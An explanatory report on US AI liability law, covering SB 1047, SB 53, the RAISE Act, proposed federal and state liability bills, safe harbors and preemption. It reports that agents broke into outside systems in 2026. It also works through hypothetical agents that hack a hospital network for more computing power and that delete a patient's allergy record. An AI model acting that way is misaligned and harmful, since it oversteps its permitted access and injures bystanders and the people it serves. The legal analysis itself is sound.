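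By August 21, Anthropic believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It most valued the requirement that developers be honest about their safety practices. Some developers had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing specifically prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Anthropic also expected the bill to push companies to do safety research, because it tied liability to the quality of a developer's protocol. A court would compare that protocol with those of competitors, so a developer with a weaker one would face a greater risk of liability.

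The bill's whistleblower protections drew much less argument. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters of opposition. Anthropic did object to them, because it thought they were broad enough for employees to abuse.

### The veto

The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day.

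OpenAI (2024) had written to Wiener a week earlier to oppose the bill. It wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", arguing that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise. The letter did not discuss liability. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected to state enforcement, but it never argued that the safety duties themselves were wrong. Anthropic also thought federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted Congress would act in time.

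Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He didn't mention the liability terms as a reason for the veto. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the idea that the state should leave the matter to Congress.

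The bill's text supports the point about size, since it would not have covered a model trained for $50 million to design viruses. But that is a reason to cover small dangerous models as well as large ones. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a developer's duties concerned catastrophic harm, even if most of the model's work was mundane. A law that regulated only how AI is used would also have trouble preventing the dangers Wiener had in mind, because while a hospital or a bank can follow such rules, someone planning to attack a water plant won't.

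### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, which Wiener used in drafting a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, the same period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

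SB 53 doesn't require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe or ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, so Newsom was evidently willing to accept a size threshold in a law that required less of developers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That is a harsh description of the final version of SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests.

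New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law still requires disclosure and the reporting of incidents within 72 hours, but it drops the ban.

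The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. Under its newer law, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limits are $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power could have been fined $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. Neither of the newer laws lets victims sue for damages over a violation.

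A violation could cost a developer much more as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. Under California's version of negligence per se, which some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs rely on, courts presume carelessness only if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant can then try to rebut that presumption. New York courts ask similar questions about a statute's purpose.

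The clinic's patient would struggle to use this rule. SB 53 targets catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer would argue that the law was not meant to prevent one allergic reaction. Even without the presumption, a broken safety commitment could still be evidence of carelessness if it related to deleting files.

After a catastrophe, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, which would be harder for some violations than for others. A late incident report would count as a cause only if a prompt one would have led someone to prevent the disaster. It would be easier to link an attack on a power grid to the developer's failure to run a cybersecurity test it had promised in its framework.

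## What liability bills have American legislators proposed since SB 1047?

Since Newsom's veto, legislators have proposed bills that go further on liability than SB 1047 did. Most would let injured people sue, and several would make developers pay for some harm even if they had been careful. None appears to have become law.

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that companies should pay if agents they recklessly build "crash a hospital ER" (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). A similar hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on its own computers. Nobody tells the agent to attack anything, but it breaks into a hospital's network in search of more computing power and disables the records system. The outage delays a surgery, causing a patient $2 million of harm, and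 the hospital spends $5 million on repairs. Under current law, the patient could sue for negligence, but courts might treat the hospital's loss as purely financial and deny the hospital compensation.

### Treating AI as a product

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate in 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Hawley compared this to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car, according to RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Under the text of Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim could win by proving that the harm resulted from any of these:

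- careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- a broken promise about what the system would do
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it

Only the last is strict liability, and its wording closely follows section 402A of the Second Restatement. A victim who alleges careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, as under the Third Restatement. But the bill requires this only for careless design claims, so a victim could try to avoid it by presenting the same flaw as a strict liability claim.

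If the developer had sold the agent to a customer who was running it when it attacked the hospital, the patient would have a strong case. The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not argue that hacking was never part of the design. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself. The patient could recover the $2 million plus legal fees.

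The patient would do much worse in the original case, because the developer had neither sold nor distributed the agent it was testing. A judge might still apply the bill, since its definition of a developer includes companies that build AI for their own use. More likely, the patient would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place unless that law conflicts with the new rules.

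The only private plaintiffs the bill names are individuals and classes of individuals, so a company like the hospital would have to either persuade an attorney general to act or file its own suit under state law. This is despite the bill covering financial injury and the heading of its main section referring to harm to a "business or consumer".

The bill protects deployers more than developers. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss from the case any deployer that neither substantially modified the system nor deliberately misused it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, so the clinic's software supplier could owe damages for the developer's mistake.

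Developers could no longer use contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability. This could greatly affect current practice. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened years earlier. This retroactivity is probably the strongest objection to the bill, since nobody can go back and take precautions. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary restates the rule without defending it. The sponsors' general defense of the bill, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, is that it leaves companies free to innovate and holds them accountable for their choices.

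A better defense of the retroactive rule is that careless developers were already liable under state law. This defense applies to physical injuries, but not to purely financial losses that victims could not have recovered before. The Supreme Court has allowed some retroactive liability, such as a law that made coal companies compensate former miners with black lung disease. But in 1998 it struck down a law that charged a former coal operator for the health care of people who had worked for it decades earlier.

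The bill also defines AI very broadly. The definition includes software that uses "static" computational methods to help people make decisions, which could describe an ordinary scheduling program. It sets no minimum size for the company or the model.

In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. Its liability terms resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years and impose a duty of care on chatbot makers. Violations of that duty would be treated as unfair or deceptive practices under federal consumer law. The duty wouldn't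 help the patient in the hospital example, because the agent was not conversing with anyone.

Blackburn says she wants a single federal rulebook. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the draft would displace some state AI laws but let states adopt stronger protections and keep many general ones. Companies would still face different rules in different states. The exception for stronger protections would help victims, since a weak federal rule would not stop their state from offering more.

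The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, has more detail on what makes an AI model defective. It would make a frontier model a product even when the developer provides it as a service, which would defeat OpenAI's main argument on this point in the ChatGPT cases. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer secured and monitored it, and whether testing was thorough and independent. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years. If they couldn't produce them, a court could assume the missing records were unfavorable to the developer.

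In the hospital case, the patient would argue that nobody could have stopped the agent before it disabled the records system. The developer could reply that state product liability law still requires a sale, a requirement the model bill does not clearly change. If the developer had sold the agent, the patient could sue both the developer and the customer for the $2 million. Each would be liable for the full amount if its own conduct was a proximate cause of the injury.

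The bill's exception for models that someone else has "substantially altered" does not cover routine fine-tuning or any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable. A developer that published a model's weights would therefore probably remain liable if someone else trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Developers could object that they might lose a case even if they followed the best current practice, because the bill does not make that a complete defense. The institute argues in its findings that developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the training data, design choices and test results. That argument is persuasive for an agent that nobody could stop, but less so for a chatbot's words, which the bill also treats as part of the product. A state can't remove First Amendment protection by changing a definition,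 so developers would still have that defense.

### Strict liability without a defect

Under Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove a defect. The model bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, which most courts probably wouldn't do on their own. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if a frontier model caused any of the following:

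- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries can be added up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models. If chatbots from one company caused 100 unconnected suicides in a year, the company could be strictly liable for all of them.

Disruption of infrastructure has no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. If the hospital qualifies as critical infrastructure, the patient could recover $2 million and the hospital its $5 million by proving only that the model caused their losses, even though the developer was still testing the agent. The state could also seek civil penalties without the usual limit of $5 million per violation.

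But the hospital may not qualify, because the bill covers only assets whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the country or the state. A state's only major trauma center might meet that test, while a small rural hospital probably wouldn't, so two patients with identical injuries could need to prove very different things depending on the hospital.

The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, or make customers reimburse it for the damages. Deployers and users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over its models, which could make a chief executive personally liable.

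The main objection is that a developer would have to pay for some catastrophes it could not reasonably have prevented, including those that criminals cause. For open-weight models, the bill limits this liability to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. The institute defends strict liability by arguing that a few companies profit from the risk, while victims and small deployers can neither absorb nor insure against losses of this size.

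That is a good reason to charge developers first, but it doesn't mean they can pay. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, so it would do little to deter one without the means to pay a judgment.

Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 bill, would apply to much smaller harms. It would make a developer liable to people who weren't using its model if the model did something that would be a tort for a person to do. The jury would judge the model's behavior instead of the developer's precautions, so victims would not have to name a precaution the developer had skipped.

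The hospital and the patient would both benefit, because neither was using the agent. A person who broke into a hospital's network and disabled its records would clearly have committed a tort. The patient could recover $2 million by proving that the agent did this and that it caused the injury. The hospital could claim the $5 million for interference with its computers, with less risk that a court would reject the loss as purely financial.

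Comparing an agent with a person is harder when the wrong depends on what someone knew or intended. If an agent deletes a clinic's records because it confused two folders, a jury can ask whether a careful clerk would have made that mistake. It is less clear how a jury would decide whether an agent meant to deceive someone. Supporters could answer that juries already infer people's intentions from their actions, and that a jury may learn more from an agent's log than from a human defendant's testimony.

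New Jersey's A5607 would impose strict liability for injuries caused by chatbots. Families like the Raines would no longer need to show that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which may be the hardest part. The bill would probably not help the hospital's patient, because an agent that breaks into a network by itself isn't a chatbot in any ordinary sense.

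Critics can object that A5607 would also cover customer-service bots. An airline's refund bot is unlikely to injure anyone, so strict liability would seldom cost the airline much. But a pharmacy's bot could cause serious harm by recommending the wrong dose, so the pharmacy might remove a useful service to avoid the risk. Existing law makes companies liable for some of these mistakes. Dickinson Wright cites a 2024 Canadian decision that held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot told a customer.

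### Proposals after the agent intrusions

After developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems, some legislators turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act was written for people who intend to break in, but a developer whose agent does so on its own may not have intended it. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The act's rule against recklessly causing damage applies only if someone first intentionally accessed a computer without authorization.

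On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil suits, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

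MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has described the bill as aimed at companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". But the bill's phrases "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are terms of negligence, which requires less fault than recklessness. After the disclosures of 2026, any frontier developer has reason to know that its agents might hack, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

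In the hospital case, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to isolate or monitor the agent properly. Current law lets hacking victims sue if they lost at least $5,000, so the hospital's $5 million repair bill would qualify.

The patient's position is less certain. The current act allows some suits when hacking interferes with medical care or physically injures someone, but it defines "damage" and "loss" mainly in terms of computers and data. Unless the new bill changes those definitions, the developer could argue that only the hospital can sue under it. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim for the $2 million.

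The threat of prison is the most controversial part. Participants at a Washington panel that October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). Prison is a severe punishment for what might be ordinary carelessness about safeguards. Murphy argues that executives will develop AI responsibly if they could go to prison for the damage it does. Unlike damages, criminal penalties could also deter the managers of a company too poor to pay for a catastrophe.

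Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws could be of limited use against AI companies because they require proof of intent. He recommended that Congress make AI developers strictly liable. The hospital's patient would then not have to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Hawley predicted that companies would train agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. Two other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, were more worried about falling behind China.

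Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in the House on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat's draft, released the same day, would help people harmed by AI seek damages.

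Congress could make such suits easier in several ways. A federal right to sue would do little for the hospital's patient if the patient still had to prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability would remove that requirement. If the difficulty was tracing the attack to the developer's agent, a rule that shifted the burden of proof or required the developer to hand over its logs would help more. Opponents could object that any of these changes would encourage weak suits against small developers. Trahan's case is strongest for bystanders, because they never chose to use the agent.

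The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, discussed a different approach with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Victims can enforce a duty of care in tort law, but this one would be enforced mainly by the government. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test its models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators also wanted to let the government block a model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court.

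None of the reported terms would let the hospital or its patient sue for damages. Either might use a breach of the duty as evidence in a state negligence case, unless the new law displaced their claim. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a provision that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. An attack on one hospital may not count as one of those risks. If it did, and "laws" included tort law, the patient could be worse off than today.

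Klobuchar defended the plan as a way for government experts to test models for the greatest dangers, and Thune said Congress could add safeguards without losing the AI race. Testing before release could prevent harms that no company could pay for afterward, but it would not compensate people who were harmed anyway. The plan would therefore work better if it did not limit victims' existing legal claims.

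### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Basis of the developer's liability | Harm covered | Who may sue | Main defenses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken promise or strict liability for a defect | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological | Individuals and attorneys general | No defect or carelessness; someone else's modification was the sole cause | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
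| Blackburn draft | Similar, plus a duty of care for chatbots | Similar | Victims; federal consumer enforcement for chatbots | Likely similar | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect in a frontier model | Harm under state product liability law | People with a state product liability claim | No defect; unforeseeable alteration by others | Model bill |
| ARCH Act | Strict liability for frontier developers | Catastrophes, including disruption of infrastructure | Victims and the state attorney general | Threshold not met; model not the cause | Model bill |
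| Rhode Island S0358 | The model's conduct would be a tort if a person did it | Harm to non-users | Non-users | A person would not have been liable | 2025 bill |
| New Jersey A5607 | Strict liability | Injuries from chatbots | Injured people | Chatbot not the cause | Bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Inadequate safeguards despite reason to know of hacking ability | Hacking damage and loss | Hacking victims and attorneys general | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
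| CLAIM Act | Easier suits against developers | Harm to third parties | Third parties | Depends on the final standard | Draft, October 2026 |
| Senate duty of care | Failure to take reasonable steps | Catastrophic risks | The federal government | Reasonable steps; court challenge to a blocked release | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. On the same day, President Trump and AI executives announced a voluntary safety commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", but people harmed by AI can't sue to enforce a moral commitment. The AI Agent Accountability Act was still a proposal on November 9, according to Dickinson Wright.

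Any federal bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The AI LEAD Act would also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate, because Durbin is retiring.

Democrats will control both houses, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and they will have 56 senators. Even if every Democrat supported a liability bill, they would need four Republicans, possibly including Hawley. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Such an agreement would favor a duty of care, like the one he discussed with Thune and Klobuchar, over a broad right to sue.

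States may act sooner. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the midterms. The Future of Life Institute's model bills are written for state legislatures, and either would cover harm to a state's residents even if the developer was based elsewhere.

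## Should compliance with safety rules protect developers from lawsuits?

A company can follow every safety rule and still lose a negligence case. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. The Third Restatement of Torts takes the same approach to product defects. Legislators can create a safe harbor, which protects a company from some or all lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Michigan, for example, barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs in 1996 and repealed the rule in 2023.

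### What a safe harbor changes

Without a safe harbor, a developer has to guess what a jury will consider careful, and it may hold back useful models out of caution. A safe harbor removes some of that uncertainty. It can also give developers a reason to adopt a standard they would otherwise ignore.

Suppose a developer's models cause $9 million of harm a year, and the developer pays for only a third of it because most victims can't prove carelessness. A voluntary safety standard would halve the harm and cost $2 million a year to follow. Following it would save the developer only $1.5 million in damages, so the developer wouldn't adopt it. If compliance gave the developer immunity from lawsuits, following the standard would save the full $3 million. The developer would then adopt it, and harm would fall by $4.5 million a year at a cost of $2 million.

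But the people who still got hurt would collect nothing from the developer, and it would have no financial reason to do more than the standard required. Suppose a $300,000 fix would prevent another $1.5 million of harm. Without the safe harbor, the developer would pay for the fix because it would save $500,000 in damages, but under the safe harbor it would save nothing. The result also depends on how good the standard is. If a developer could qualify by publishing a $100,000 document that prevented no accidents, it would publish the document and the public would bear the whole $9 million.

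Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with regulation on four grounds. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and they cost less to run because courts get involved only after harm. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims probably wouldn't sue, for example because they couldn't trace the cause. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors lawsuits, but a catastrophe could cost more than they own, which favors regulation.

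Shavell favored using safety regulation and liability together, and argued that compliance should not by itself excuse a company from liability. Regulators write one rule for many companies, and some of those companies pose unusual dangers or can cheaply take precautions that the rule omits. Shielding compliant companies from lawsuits is easier to defend when a regulator has examined the particular product, as the FDA does with a new drug.

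### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill was titled, would have protected developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing power. They would not have been liable for "critical harms", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from one of these:

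- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it

A developer would have lost this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and, at release, publish a report on its risk assessments. It could have skipped publishing the protocol and report if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

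These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer chose all three, and no outsider had to check them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the agency found. Read literally, the bill required developers to follow their protocols only "prior to the release of the frontier model", so a developer that stopped monitoring for dangerous use after release might have kept its protection.

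The bill would not have affected the clinic's patient, because one allergic reaction is far below the threshold. But suppose a developer carelessly released an agent that attacked hospital networks on its own. If 99 people died, their families could sue for negligence, but if 100 died, the families would have to prove that the developer was at least reckless. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act uses nearly the same threshold for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable.

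SB 3444 would have protected large developers from lawsuits even over harm they could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion catastrophe, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the developer would buy it if it expected to pay damages. Under the bill, the precaution would save the developer nothing unless a court might call skipping it reckless. Supporters could have argued that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harm that exceeds a developer's assets, so it might be worth giving up in exchange for good regulation, but the bill offered no such regulation.

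### OpenAI's change of position

At a hearing on April 9, senators discussed SB 3444 alongside bills that would have increased liability. One would have defined AI as a product, and another would have made companies liable for physical or financial harm caused by dangerous information from a chatbot. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI.

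Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf. According to Quartz (2026), Niedermeyer criticized the "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supports "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable if they were reckless or caused smaller harms. But Anthropic's opposition is consistent with its position on California's SB 1047, when it wanted the state to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

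Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of fault. Courts haven't put AI development in that category, though, so victims would have lost negligence claims. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for very little.

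In mid-May, Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* first reported the testimony. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards. OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and some people had taken this as an endorsement.

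This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted the safe harbor, and the links to European and federal standards were also conditions of it. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have had almost no effect. OpenAI also expressed no reservations about the safe harbor in its April statement. A commenter on the Transformer article objected that OpenAI had testified for a bill with a liability shield and was now presenting its silence about the shield as neutrality.

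OpenAI now endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes more, or that its public affairs chief might be "simply reading the room". On May 22, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### What Illinois passed instead

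Trade groups, including one backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315, but the Illinois House passed it unanimously on May 27 and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

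From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's main safety and disclosure rules. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

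Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or to correct false information in it. The act gives victims no new right to sue. But its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a developer that passes its audit can still lose a negligence case.

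The audits could help either side in such a case. Auditors must describe material deviations from the act's requirements, so a plaintiff may learn that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. A developer with a clean audit can show it to the jury as evidence of care. That evidence would be weaker if the plaintiff could show that the developer wrote an inadequate framework, because the auditor checks compliance with that framework.

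### Immunity when a professional uses the model

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune when its product made an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish technical documents about the model, including how it is supposed to behave, and clearly document its known limitations and failures for professionals. Reckless developers would not be immune. Congress did not pass the bill by December 1, 2025, when it was due to take effect.

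The bill assumes that professionals can check a model's answers. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a child's dose of a drug and gets a figure ten times too high. If a careful doctor would have noticed the error, the parents can sue the doctor. Doctors who had to pay for a model's mistakes would have a reason to choose a reliable one, which could also encourage developers to make safer models. Galasso and Luo's findings on medical instruments are consistent with this.

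But suppose the model is usually right and a careful doctor would have trusted the answer. The doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the family may get nothing, even if the developer was careless. As models improve, professionals will have less reason to double-check them, so this gap will grow.

The bill would also give a developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a new and material failure. A patient injured during those 30 days could sue only if the developer's conduct was reckless or fell under another exception, such as fraud.

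The RISE Act would probably not have protected the developer in the clinic's case, because a receptionist was using the agent. The developer could argue that the doctor also relied on the agent's work when reading the patient's record, but the doctor didn't choose the agent or ask it to do anything.

### California's SB 813

The original version of California's SB 813 would have let private organizations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. These organizations were supposed to make sure developers took "heightened care". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification would have been an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. A developer whose model was certified when the injury happened could therefore have won even if the plaintiff proved carelessness.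 The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the bill would have protected reckless developers too.

The committee's analysis warned that immunity makes companies less careful and forces injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. It also pointed out that Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. If several organizations had won approval, developers would have had a reason to choose the most lenient. The attorney general could have removed a certifier after a model it had certified caused significant harm, but that would not have restored the victims' claims.

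The bill stalled in 2025. That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the bill's legal protection for companies. The legislature eventually removed the protection. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, and the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity or affirmative defense. By 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for approving expert AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire one.

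Under the final law, an audit that follows the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to how courts already treat compliance with safety rules. It gives developers a modest reason to get audited while leaving them a reason to do more than the standards require. The clause covers audits a developer fails as well as those it passes, so a plaintiff could use a bad result as evidence.

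Certification would have been a weak basis for immunity in any case. Trade associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). They were opposing another auditing bill, but their point is also a good reason not to let a private certificate decide a lawsuit.

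The table below assumes that a developer was careless but not reckless, and that it met every condition for protection.

| | An agent kills 200 people in a cyberattack nobody ordered | A doctor follows a model's wrong dose | The clinic's agent deletes an allergy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No suit | Patient can sue | Patient can sue |
| RISE Act | Families can sue | No suit against the developer | Patient can probably sue |
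| SB 813, original version | No suit | No suit | No suit |
| SB 813, as signed | Families can sue; any audit is evidence | Patient can sue; any audit is evidence | Patient can sue; any audit is evidence |
| SB 315 | Families can sue | Patient can sue | Patient can sue |

### How preemption can end a lawsuit without mentioning it

The RISE Act would explicitly override state claims. Congress can also remove such claims without mentioning lawsuits, because courts can infer that it meant to displace state law. They do this when federal rules leave no room for state law, when a company can't obey both, or when state law obstructs a federal goal.

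A clause that explicitly limits state law may cover more than it appears to. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery in 1996, and he sued its maker, Medtronic. The FDA had approved the device, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" included duties under tort law, because a verdict against Medtronic would in effect require a safer catheter. If Congress barred states from imposing "requirements" on frontier models, developers could use the same argument against a negligence suit.

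Congress can use a savings clause, which preserves certain state laws or claims, to keep federal safety rules from blocking state lawsuits, but this doesn't always work. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag. Federal rules had let carmakers choose between airbags and other safety equipment, and the federal statute's savings clause provided that compliance did not exempt anyone from tort liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred her suit by five votes to four, reasoning that requiring airbags would have interfered with the regulators' plan to introduce a mix of equipment. A reliable savings clause for AI would therefore have to preserve tort claims and also stop courts from inferring that federal law displaces them.

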